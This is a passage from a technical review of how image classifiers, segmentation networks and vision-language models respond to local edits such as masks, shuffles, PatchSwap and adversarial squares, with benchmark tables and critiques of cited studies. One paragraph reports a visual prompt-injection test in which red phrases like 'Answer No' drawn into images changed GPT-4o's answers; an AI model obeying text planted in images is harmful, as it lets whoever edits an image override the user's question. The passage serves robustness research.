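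Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They treated them all as safe, meaning the correct label stays the same, and used the differences between images of separate classes as unsafe changes. The largest change at any pixel couldn't separate the two groups, because many safe corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes. A cut-off based on projected displacement could exclude the unsafe changes and still allow most of the corruptions. Blur and noise had low threat even when strong, while the most severe weather and digital corruptions had high threat. DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, separated the groups about as well but needs a large pretrained network.

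For small local edits, however, projected displacement has a weakness that follows from its formula. Suppose someone replaces a share $c$ of the image with the matching part of $\tilde{x}$, and the two images differ equally strongly everywhere. The threat in the direction of $\tilde{x}$ is then

$$\frac{c\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x} - x\|^2} = 2c$$

One patch out of 196 contributes a threat of about 0.01, whether it contains sky or the one detail that identifies the object.

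A variant partly addresses this by counting only pixels inside an automatically drawn outline of the object. In an example from Muthukumar and colleagues, a background edit scores 1.4 on the ordinary measure and 0 on the variant, while a foreground edit scores 0.68 on the ordinary measure and 1.78 on the variant. The foreground scores don't fit the printed formula, which gives an edit entirely inside the outline the same score on both measures. Perhaps the edit extended past the outline, or the software rescaled the distances.

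The choice of measure can also change the ranking of models. The researchers attacked six ImageNet classifiers already trained against attacks, allowing changes of up to 16 steps per pixel. They then shrank the attacks to also stay within a limit on projected displacement. Accuracy rose for every model, as expected under a stricter limit, but by different amounts. XCiT-L12 went from 4% to 17% and overtook ViT-S-ConvStem, which went from 5% to 13%.

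### How averaging dilutes a local loss

A simple model shows why a small local edit might do little harm. Suppose a classifier divides the image into 196 patches and computes from each a number $e_i$, the evidence for the right class minus the evidence for its strongest rival. It then averages them:

$$m = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} e_i$$

The answer is right as long as the margin $m$ is positive. If every patch contributes 1, blanking one patch lowers the margin from 1 to 0.995. A global corruption that lowers every patch's contribution by 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.9, because the margin is the average of the contributions. Blanking about 20 patches would have the same effect.

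Suppose a full-range change lowers a patch's evidence by $k$, and smaller changes have proportionally smaller effects. The local edit then lowers the margin by $k/196$. By the earlier calculation, a global edit of equal Euclidean size lowers each patch's evidence by $k/14$, so it also lowers the margin by $k/14$, 14 times as much as the local edit does.

This holds only if the global edit harms every patch in the same direction. If it raises the evidence in some patches and lowers it in others at random, most of the effect cancels out. The typical change in the margin is then

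$$\frac{k/14}{\sqrt{196}} = \frac{k}{196}$$

the same as for the single patch. So a global corruption is especially damaging in this model when it pushes the evidence consistently one way, as dense fog might by hiding the same kind of detail everywhere.

Real networks depart from the model in several ways. Patches don't count equally, and one that shows an eye may matter more than fifty that show lawn. The response also isn't proportional to the size of the change. A network trained on pictures of varying brightness may hardly react to a uniform shift of 18 steps. Most importantly, patches influence one another before the final average. In the model, if 195 intact patches contribute 1 each, a single patch would have to supply evidence below −195 to change the answer. Yet Gu and colleagues found that a single adversarial patch is often enough to fool a vision transformer. BagNet, which averages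 evidence from small windows, is much closer to the model than a transformer.

### The same blur at three coverages

Wu blurred images and varied how much of each image the blur covered. The task was to find vehicles in pairs of colour and infrared pictures taken by drones. The score counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half. The baseline detector, which joins the features from the two cameras, scored 75.5 without blur. It retained 95.8% of that score when blur covered a quarter of the image, 93.0% when it covered half, and 90.1% when it covered the whole image.

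Retention falls by 4.2, 7.0 and 9.9 points. If the loss were proportional to coverage, blurring a quarter of the image would lower retention by about 2.5 points, but it lowered it by 4.2, over 40% of the full loss. The classifiers tested by Gu and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. DeiT-S reached only about a fifth of its whole-image fooling rate when nearly half of the patches were corrupted.

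The difference probably comes from the task. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image and can base it on the clean half. A detector has to find every vehicle, and clean asphalt elsewhere doesn't help much with a blurred van. A corrupted region also touches a larger share of the vehicles than its share of the image area. In a 640-pixel image, a 320-pixel square covers 25% of the area but touches about 32% of evenly spread vehicles that are 40 pixels wide. Sixteen separate 80-pixel squares cover the same area and touch about 56%.

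Wu also varied the width of the whole-image blur, which allows a rough conversion between extent and severity. With the blur width halved, the baseline retained 95.0%. If the local test used the standard width, blurring a quarter of the image did about as much harm as blurring the whole image at half that width. This equivalence applies to this detector and this kind of picture. It can't serve as a general definition of equal strength, because matching edits by the harm they do to one model assumes the result that a robustness test is meant to measure.

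### Errors outside the corrupted region

Wu's score combines vehicles inside and outside the blurred area, so it can't show whether the damage spreads. Semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel, allows a direct test. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, score the pixels inside and outside the edit separately. If $M_i$ is 1 for an edited pixel and 0 for a clean one, and $r_i$ is 1 if the network labels the pixel correctly, the two accuracies are

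$$A_{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_i M_i r_i}{\sum_i M_i}, \qquad A_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_i (1 - M_i) r_i}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)}$$

The inside accuracy measures how well a network can infer damaged content from what is left and from the surroundings, while the outside accuracy measures whether the edit also causes errors where the picture is intact. To compare networks, the researchers compute a relative corruption error for each region, which is one minus the relative accuracy there.

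They tested 14 networks on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. They divided each image into 256×256-pixel blocks and corrupted each block with a probability of one half. The table shows the accuracies of seven of the networks, in percent, at the highest severity. The two SegFormers are the only transformers among the 14.

| Network | Clean image | Snow, inside | Snow, outside | Noise, inside | Noise, outside |
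|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 77.7 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 19.6 | 69.9 | 34.8 | 73.0 |
| BiSeNet-R101 | 82.3 | 19.8 | 68.2 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| DeepLabV3-ResNet | 80.6 | 22.3 | 66.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepLabV3-MobileNet | 76.7 | 25.2 | 59.9 | 20.2 | 57.6 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 11.6 | 60.4 | 15.6 | 59.8 |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0 | 18.2 | 61.2 | 12.2 | 52.8 |

The clean scores are low for Cityscapes, where networks usually label well over 90% of pixels correctly. These scores are probably averages over the classes, which would give a rare class such as "train" as much weight as "road".

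In most of the networks, errors spread well beyond the corrupted blocks. PIDNet-S lost 27 points on uncorrupted pixels, while SegFormer-B1 lost 3. At this severity, the two SegFormers were the most accurate of all 14 networks outside the blocks under snow, noise and brightness changes. Inside the blocks, their advantage was clear only for noise, and under snow both DeepLabV3 networks did slightly better than either SegFormer. The scores inside the blocks therefore don't fully support the paper's summary that convolutional networks are significantly vulnerable to natural local corruption and transformers are more robust.

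When snow covered a small part of the image, the DeepLabV3 networks were about as robust as the SegFormers both inside and outside the snow. As the coverage grew, the DeepLabV3 networks' errors rose faster. With noise, the SegFormers were more robust even at low coverage.

Accuracy outside the noisy blocks can drop because the noise disturbs the features of distant pixels, or because the clean pixels lack context, as when half of a bus lies in a noisy block and the visible half looks like a wall. Repeating the test with blurred or inpainted blocks that hide the same content would help distinguish these causes.

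### The opposite result under attack

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also attacked the networks by optimising the pixels in a square at the centre of the image. Unlike an ordinary adversarial patch, this one could change each pixel by at most 16 or 32 intensity steps, so the original content stayed recognisable. They scored only the pixels outside the square, because accuracy inside it falls close to zero for any network.

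Here the transformers did much worse. With a 100×100-pixel square, accuracy outside it fell from 73% to 25% at 16 steps and to 17% at 32 steps. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet was far more robust. PSPNet, a convolutional network that pools information over large parts of the image, also lost a lot of accuracy with a 200×200-pixel square.

A 100-by-100-pixel square covers about 0.5% of a full-size Cityscapes image. By the square-root rule, changing its pixels by 16 steps has the same Euclidean size as changing the whole image by about 1 step, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. The researchers shrank the images before testing, so the true equivalent is somewhat larger but still tiny. The content of the edit mattered far more than its size. SegFormer-B1 lost 3 points outside the corrupted blocks when severe noise covered half the image, whereas a faint pattern covering a small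 fraction of that area can make a transformer fail almost everywhere.

The researchers attribute both results to global attention, much as Gu and colleagues did for classifiers. But the segmentation evidence is limited because it comes from two sizes of one transformer family, and the training recipe differed between networks.

Finding the worst case is harder for segmentation than for classification because an attack has to change thousands of pixel labels at once, and what works against "road" pixels may not work against "car" pixels. A single attack tends to concentrate on the largest class. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues therefore run several attacks on the same square, each targeting only the pixels that are still labeled correctly after all the previous attacks. They count a pixel as misclassified if any attack changed its label to a wrong one.

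For the SegFormers, this raised the relative corruption error outside a 200-pixel square from about 0.6 with one attack to about 0.95 with five. The second figure combines the failures from five different altered images, much as the fooling rate at the worst position combines failures at different positions. It is the relevant figure for someone who needs to know whether any given pixel can be trusted, but it overstates the share of correctly labelled pixels that a single attack made the network mislabel.

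Moving the square from the centre to the bottom-left corner made little difference to the transformers. The convolutional networks varied more: the relative error changed by about 0.05 for BiSeNet-R101 and 0.06 for PSPNet.

### Combining two kinds of network

Since the two families have opposite weaknesses, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried averaging their outputs:

$$g = \gamma f_1 + (1 - \gamma) f_2$$

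Here $f_1$ contains the class probabilities from a convolutional network that resists attacks, such as DeepLabV3, and $f_2$ those from a SegFormer. The combination's accuracy under noise was compared with that of the SegFormer alone, and its accuracy under attack with that of the convolutional network alone. The attacks targeted the combination itself, which is a fairer test than reusing attacks made for one of its two networks.

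With the combination at $\gamma = 0.4$, the convolutional network largely kept its resistance to attack and made substantially fewer errors under noise. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall and sometimes improved. The trade-off was especially good with DeepLabV3 networks.

The paper is inconsistent about which network has the 40% weight. In the formula, it belongs to the convolutional network. But the text describes a larger $\gamma$ as improving robustness to noise and weakening resistance to attacks, which would fit if $\gamma$ were the SegFormer's weight. Simple arithmetic also favours that reading. Suppose an attack makes the SegFormer completely certain of a wrong class. With a weight of 0.4, the convolutional network can still outvote it if

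$$0.6\,(p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}) > 0.4$$

where the two probabilities are the convolutional network's own. It therefore has to prefer the right class by more than 0.67. If the SegFormer had a weight of 0.6, nothing could outvote it. In either case, the combination has to run two networks on every image, which may be too slow for a car.

### Whether global scores predict local ones

Malik and colleagues ran ImageNet-C as well as masking and shuffling tests, so their results let us compare rankings directly. They also tested images whose backgrounds they had replaced with textures optimised to mislead a classifier. This edit is local in that it leaves the object intact, although the edited region is usually large. The table shows results for their five "base" models. They scale the mean corruption error (lower is better) to ResNet-50 rather than AlexNet, and give accuracies (higher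 is better) in percent.

| Network | Mean corruption error | Half masked, 16-pixel masks | Shuffled, grid size 8 | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 42.3 | 89.2 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| MambaVision-B | 49.6 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| VMamba-B | 53.8 | 90.9 | 80.8 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.9 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.4 |
| Swin-B | 65.0 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.1 |

Swin-B had the worst score on global corruptions and the best under masking. ViT-B had the best global score but came last on shuffled images and on misleading backgrounds. Malik and colleagues suggest that ViT-B owed its global score to pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. The rankings for global corruption and masking still differ without ViT-B, since MambaVision-B then has the best global score and the worst masking score.

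Spearman's rank correlation summarises this. If $D_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks in two tests of $n$ models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the five base models, the global score has a correlation of −0.5 with both masking and shuffling, but five models are far too few to establish a negative relationship. Including the small and tiny versions gives 15 models and correlations of about 0.18 for masking and 0.27 for shuffling. Neither is distinguishable from zero, and the 15 models aren't independent, since they belong to five families.

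The mismatch may have more to do with the kind of damage than with its extent. Masking and shuffling differ from fog or noise in both, but when Gu and colleagues applied the same corruptions and varied only how much of the image they covered, the transformers stayed ahead of their convolutional counterparts. A global blur score may therefore predict performance on a blurred patch fairly well, even if it doesn't predict performance on a black one. But this evidence comes from only two pairs of networks.

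A proper test would apply each corruption to many models, at several coverages and at both random and worst positions. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between local and global scores with reasonable reliability takes roughly 30 independent models. The test would also have to account for clean accuracy, which can raise both scores without any shared robustness. None of the studies that tested both local and global corruption has compared enough models in this way.

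## Local edits in tests of vision-language models

In most vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, a small network called the projector passes them to a language model, and the language model writes the answer.

What a local edit tests depends on the question. If a mask covers a dog's collar and the model still names the dog, that counts in its favour. But if the question is about the colour of the collar, the mask has removed the information needed to answer it. A model that still answers "red" may have been relying on the question's wording or the usual colour of collars, rather than on the collar in the image.

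### Relevant and irrelevant edits

A test can separate these cases by editing each image twice. The relevant edit covers the part of the image that the question depends on, and the irrelevant edit covers an area of the same size elsewhere, with the same fill. For $n$ questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, let $a_i$ be the original answer, and $a_i^{\text{rel}}$ and $a_i^{\text{irr}}$ the answers after the two edits. The two sensitivities are

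$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i^{\text{rel}} \neq a_i], \qquad S_{\text{irr}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i^{\text{irr}} \neq a_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. A model that uses the right evidence has a high relevant sensitivity and a low irrelevant one. In the invented example below, three models answer 100 questions about collars, first with the collar masked and then with a piece of lawn masked.

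| | Collar masked, answer changes | Collar masked, answer stays | Lawn masked, answer changes | Lawn masked, answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 4 | 96 |
| Model B | 12 | 88 | 3 | 97 |
| Model C | 72 | 28 | 55 | 45 |

Only model A responds mainly to the loss of the evidence, with a gap of 66 points between its two sensitivities, compared with 9 for B and 17 for C. B hardly reacts when the collar disappears, which suggests that it mostly guesses, and C reacts to almost any mask. Pooling the two edits hides these differences and makes B look the most robust, because its answers change in 7.5% of cases, compared with 37% for A and 63.5% for C.

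Even a perfect model wouldn't reach a relevant sensitivity of 100% if it has to choose an answer. Suppose the mask removes all the evidence for a share $u$ of the questions, and the model then guesses evenly among $k$ options. It picks its old answer again with probability $1/k$, so

$$S_{\text{rel}} = u\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The limit is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 75% for questions with four options. Letting the model reply that it can't tell removes this limit. The researcher also has to check that the edit has removed every clue to the answer, because a matching red lead may still reveal the colour of the collar.

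*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) mentions two earlier tests that edit part of an image. MM-R³ (2024) hides regions that are relevant to the question, while CARETS (2022) removes irrelevant ones.

### How often answers change anyway

An irrelevant mask may change an answer simply because the model is unstable. To measure this instability, Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, eight shifts in all. Columns pushed off one side reappeared on the other, so no pixels were lost. The questions came from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that require different answers, so a model can't do well from the wording alone. The table gives percentages.

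| Model | Answers changed, average over shifts | Images with a change under at least one shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 |

The last two are commercial models, since superseded, and their results cover only the first 560 images. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, but a hosted model can still answer identical requests differently, so the shifts may not have caused all of these changes. LLaVA-1.5's low rate may also be misleading, because the model shrinks every image to 336 pixels, which reduces a 16-pixel shift of a 1,024-pixel image to about 5 pixels.

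These rates provide a baseline for local edits. If an irrelevant mask changes 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on the same questions, that is only about one percentage point more than a harmless shift changes. The baseline must also use the same number of attempts, so a researcher who tries a mask at eight positions and counts every image with at least one change should compare the result with 17%, not 6%. If the changes were independent, the rate over eight attempts would be $1 - 0.94^8$, or about 39%, so the unstable answers are concentrated in a minority of images.

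The model does little better than guessing on many of those images. In a related analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 71% of the samples kept the same answer under every visual edit, and the model got 88% of them right. Its overall accuracy was 78.7%, so its accuracy on the samples whose answers changed was about 56%. Most NaturalBench questions have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%.

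The baseline also varies with the type of question. On SeedBench, a broader benchmark, at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of the images with counting questions but 14% of those with questions about the overall scene. If a mask changes more answers about counting than about the scene, the gap may therefore only reflect this existing difference in sensitivity.

One local edit in the study adds a short red phrase, such as "Answer 'No'", near the centre of the image. The text rarely hid anything important, yet at least one of the six phrases changed GPT-4o's answer on 92% of images, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 9% for LLaVA-1.5. On average, a phrase changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers. Two of the phrases asked for "Maybe" or "I don't know", which would change almost any answer if the model complied. Complying with only those two would produce an average of about 33%. GPT-4o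 may therefore have read the text correctly and treated it as an instruction, which is a serious weakness but a different one from failing to see the picture.

### Masks among 49 kinds of damage

A benchmark can also make a model look robust because many of its questions don't require the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measure this by running each model without any image. They call the difference in accuracy the visual gain, and divide the loss caused by an edit by it:

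$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}}$$

The visual gain (the benefit of seeing the image) averaged 46.7 points on MMBench, a test of perception and reasoning, but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions with ten options. A 5-point loss is therefore about 11% of the visual gain on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro.

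A small loss of accuracy on damaged images can be misleading. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the images and about 24% without them, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Averaged over all the kinds of damage, its accuracy rose by about half a point. It probably appears robust on this benchmark because it makes little use of the images.

VLM-RobustBench has 49 image edits, 42 of them at three severities. Three of the edits mask part of the image, either in the centre, at a random place or in a grid pattern. The random mask covers 5%, 15% or 25% of the image. Edits that add text, watermarks or borders also leave most of the image unchanged, but the masks are most similar to the other local tests. The main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

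Saxena and colleagues list the five most harmful edits for each model at each severity, which allows a partial ranking. On MMBench at the lowest severity, a grid or random mask was among the five for seven of the nine models, with losses of 1.1 to 2.8 points. Shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered scores by similar amounts. Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered them by 5.6 to 10.7 points.

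At the highest severity, the centre mask was among the five worst edits for three models. It lowered Molmo2-4B's score by 9.0 points, slightly less than zoom blur (10.0) and more than any kind of noise. Shot noise lowered the scores of Gemma-3-12B and the two smaller InternVL models by about 13 points, and no mask was among their five worst edits. Enlarging the image by interpolation lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, more than any of these edits.

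Masks therefore do less harm than the worst blurs, and whether they do more harm than noise depends on the model. But the categories aren't matched in strength, and the masks are placed without regard to the question. A large mask in the centre often hides the answer, so part of the drop in performance is what any model should show. The paper's error scores for whole categories can't be used to compare categories, because they divide each model's errors by those of a reference model on the same category. A low score for noise shows only that a model handles noise better than the reference model does.

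On MMMU-Pro, a mask was on the list for six of the nine models at the lowest severity, three at medium severity and two at the highest. At the highest severity, the grid mask lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by 7.4 points. But the sample is small. The paper reports 532 questions, while its printed accuracies are consistent with a total of 324, in which case 7.4 points would be 24 questions.

Average losses also understate how many answers change, because some wrong answers become right. At the lowest severity on MMBench, 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

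### Shuffled photographs and edge maps

Tests that shuffle images for vision-language models began with retrieval, in which a model such as CLIP has to find the caption that belongs to a picture. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that models can do well on this task with little use of order or arrangement. This is plausible because the captions mostly mention different things. A model can pick out "a dog chasing a cat" from captions about boats and kitchens just by recognising a dog and a cat, and it needs their arrangement only if "a cat chasing a dog" is also on the list.

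In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested three models that write their answers, each with 7 billion parameters and dating from 2023 or early 2024. They showed the models photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and asked them to choose the right object from a list. One edit shuffled the image at grid size 4, with cells a quarter of the image wide, or 84 pixels at LLaVA-1.5's input size. Another reduced the photograph to an edge map, which keeps outlines but removes colour and texture. The table gives the accuracy of the written answers in percent.

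| | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |
| Shuffled | 65.2 | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| Edge map | 52.4 | 53.2 | 50.1 |

Shuffling lowered the LLaVA models' scores by about 2 points, and edge maps lowered them by about 15. InstructBLIP's scores fell by 7 and 10 points, respectively. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on texture than on shape.

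The models are unlikely to be answering from the list of choices without using the image, which could also explain a small loss from shuffling. On a similar recognition task in the paper, which used Pascal VOC photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 90.2%, while a language model without the image scored 8.7%, close to chance.

The conclusion about texture is weaker because the two edits differ in strength, which was also the problem in the dispute over convolutional networks. Cells this large keep all the colour and the outlines of many parts, sometimes of whole objects, whereas the edge map removes colour, texture and shading everywhere. The models still kept between 78% and 84% of their accuracy on edge maps, so they could recognise many objects from outlines alone.

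The wording of the prompt may also be a problem. In the recognition prompt printed in the paper, the models have to name the "central" object. Shuffling doesn't change what that object is, but it can move it to a corner and put another in the middle, and then the original label no longer fits the question.

Chandhok and colleagues also came close to directly testing relevant evidence, by replacing the object with a plain silhouette. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 41.7%, so it still named many objects whose surface it couldn't see. When the researchers also made the background white, leaving only the silhouette, accuracy fell about 22 points further, to 19.4%. With the object intact, a black background raised accuracy by only 1.0 point and a white one lowered it by only 3.9 points. A background that barely matters while the object is visible can therefore become important when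 the object is hidden.

To find out what information the image encoder kept, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output. Shuffling lowered this classifier's accuracy by about 4 points for the two LLaVA models, roughly twice the loss in their written answers. In a separate test with noise, blur and snow, the answers also appeared more stable than the encoder's features. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that this stability is an illusion, because the language model never made full use of the visual information and losing unused details can't harm the answers.

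### PatchSwap

Most masks look artificial, and a shuffle disturbs the whole image. In *SIVA-RL*, Tang, Ning and colleagues (2026) use PatchSwap, an edit that overwrites some patches with distant patches from the same image. They lay a grid over the image so that each cell matches one visual token as the language model receives it. In Qwen2.5-VL, which merges four 14-pixel patches into a token, a cell is 28 pixels wide.

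The procedure marks a share $\eta$ of the cells as candidates and overwrites each candidate with probability $\rho$, so the average coverage is $\eta\rho$. For every cell $u$ that it overwrites, it picks a random source $s(u)$ among the cells that aren't candidates and lie at least a minimum distance away:

$$\tilde{p}_u = \begin{cases} p_{s(u)} & \text{if cell } u \text{ is overwritten} \\ p_u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

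PatchSwap copies one cell over another rather than exchanging them, so the source cell appears twice and the overwritten content is lost. Because a piece of lawn may replace a dog's eye, for example, the colour histogram is preserved only approximately, whereas a full shuffle preserves it exactly. PatchSwap avoids large blank areas but still creates seams.

Before using the edit in training, Tang and colleagues compared it with two other edits on 1,800 questions, 200 from each of nine benchmarks. Their model answered 906 correctly with the original images. The table shows what happened to these answers after each edit.

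| Edit | Answer became wrong | Answer stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image black | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| Random mask | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| PatchSwap | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The black-image result is the most informative. Nearly a third of the correct answers stayed correct without any picture, through clues in the question or lucky guesses. If the same questions were also answered correctly under PatchSwap, they would account for 84% of the answers that stayed correct under it (32.2 of 38.2 points), and few of those answers would be evidence of robust vision.

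PatchSwap was also only 6 points less harmful than removing the whole image, which is a large effect for an edit meant to be local. Some of the answers may have changed for reasons other than the edit. The comparison doesn't include a second run on the original images, which would show how many correct answers become wrong without any edit.

### Using the change in the answer as a training signal

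SIVA-RL uses these mixed results to decide what to teach the model. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and is rewarded for the correct ones, whether or not it used the image. Other methods add a rule for each type of edit, for example that the model should always react to a destructive mask, while Tang and colleagues decide separately for each question whether it should react.

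During training, a frozen copy of the model answers each question several times with the original image and several times with the edited one. The reward drop $\Delta$ is the copy's success rate with the original image minus its success rate with the edited one. If the copy is right seven times out of eight with the original and once out of eight after PatchSwap, $\Delta$ is 0.75, and training pushes the model to react more strongly to the edit. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, training keeps the model's behaviour on the two images similar. Cases in between count less or not at all, as do questions the copy can't answer reliably with the original image.

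To measure the reaction, the method takes an answer written for the original image and compares the probability of each word or word fragment under the two images:

$$d = e^{z} - z - 1, \qquad z = \log \frac{p_{\text{edited}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability stays the same, $d$ is 0. If it halves, $d$ is about 0.19. With $D$ as the average of $d$ over the answer, the two extra penalties are

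$$\max(0,\; m_{\text{sen}} - D) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\; D - m_{\text{inv}})$$

The first applies when the reward drop is large and penalises a reaction smaller than $m_{\text{sen}}$. The second applies when the drop is small and penalises a reaction larger than $m_{\text{inv}}$.

With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the average score on the nine benchmarks rose from 47.9% to 53.9%. On the four that depend most on vision, it rose from 43.0% to 50.6%. Nearly two thirds of the gain on those four came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 75.2%. The overall score also improved for the 7-billion-parameter model and with another training algorithm.

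These are scores on unedited images, so they don't show that the model now uses the right patch. Tang and colleagues caution that a large drop may come from artefacts of the edit, and that a stable answer may reflect an irrelevant edit, redundant evidence or a guess from the wording.

The last possibility is a problem for the second penalty. If the model answers correctly without using the image, PatchSwap won't change its success rate, and training then encourages the model to keep ignoring the edit. Repeating the check with a black image would expose many of these cases, because the model would still answer correctly. Training could then leave them out.

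### Stable features and repeated looks at the image

Training for stability can also target the visual features instead of the answers. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) first observed that as they damaged images more, LLaVA-1.6's visual features varied more and it described more objects that weren't there, an error known as hallucination.

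Their method, INFUSE, makes 100 randomly masked copies of each training image and averages their features after the projector. It then pulls the features of the intact image towards this average. If the features of individual copies scatter around their true mean with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the average of $K$ copies satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{z} - \mu\|^2 \leq \frac{d\sigma^2}{K}$$

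so the typical error with 100 copies is a tenth of that with one. A further bound limits how much an edit can change the chance of a hallucination. As Sarker and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee a lower rate. A model that mentions a chair in every picture is perfectly stable.

INFUSE reduced hallucinations on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 7.8% to 4.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 8.3% to 3.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 5.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These drops can't be attributed to masking alone, because the training also used corrected descriptions and matched images with text.

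Random masks are as likely to cover small details as any other part of an image, so those details can be lost. If 60% of an image is masked at random, an object that fits into one patch is visible in only 40% of the copies and contributes less to the average. INFUSE preserved accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, so any loss of detail was apparently small. Scoring is also a problem if the list of correct objects comes from the original photograph. A model then gets credit for naming a dog that the mask completely hides, even though naming it is an error by the standard of relevant sensitivity.

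A model that writes out long reasoning may also look at the image early and then drift away from it. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, traced this through attention. For every word or word fragment, they measured the share of attention $c_t$ that went to the image and compared it with the average $b_t$ over the previous 16 positions:

$$z_t = \frac{\max(0,\; c_t - b_t)}{b_t}$$

If the share rises from an average of 10% to 16%, $z_t$ is 0.6. The researchers call such a rise a visual revisit. Revisits recurred in correct answers but more often stopped after the opening in wrong ones. Blocking attention to the image at these peaks lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination, more than blocking it at random other positions. Some of this difference is expected, because the model attends more to the image at a peak, so blocking removes more attention. According to Kang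 and colleagues, however, control analyses show that the amount of attention doesn't explain the signal.

Their training method, also called RECAP, gives more credit to reasoning steps that lead up to a revisit. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench to 66.6%, compared with 62.8% for ordinary GRPO training, and Kang and colleagues report that the gains persisted on damaged images. Blocking attention hides the whole image at one moment in the reasoning, whereas a patch mask hides one region throughout. The two tests can therefore disagree even when the model used the right patch, because a model that has already written "the collar is red" can still answer correctly after losing access to the image.

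## Training and certifying models against local edits

Training on edited images can make a model more robust to local edits, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker. Certification proves, for some images, that no patch up to a given size can cause a wrong prediction, whatever its content or position. PatchCleanser, a leading certification method, masks the image many times and compares the model's predictions, so it needs a model that can classify masked images. On traffic signs, it certified 4.8% of images with an ordinarily trained network and 60.0% with one trained on masked images.

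### Training with random masks

Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor introduced in 2017, puts a square mask at a random place in each training image and keeps the original label. Random Erasing, from the same year, uses rectangles of varying size and shape, usually filled with random pixels. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes Cutout as a way to raise accuracy on clean images, but Cutout also prepares a network for masking tests. DeiT's usual training includes Random Erasing, which may have helped the DeiT models in the masking experiments of 2021.

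Training on masked images can improve a network's score on a masking test without making it use more of the image. The network learns that a flat square with sharp edges is unrelated to the class, so the square itself disrupts the prediction less, even if the network still relies on the same features.

It may also learn a spare feature. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by an eye in the middle of the picture. PatchCleanser's version of Cutout puts two 128×128 masks on each 224×224 training image. If each mask is centred on a random pixel, with any overhang cut off, the share of training images in which the eye disappears is

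$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{128}{224}\right)^2\right)^2 \approx 55\%$$

For those images, the network needs another feature, such as an ear or a collar, but not the dog's overall shape. It can then pass many masking tests by switching between two small features.

### Masking the patches that matter most

Random masks often cover unimportant parts of the image. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, therefore train the network on images in which the patches it is most sensitive to are corrupted.

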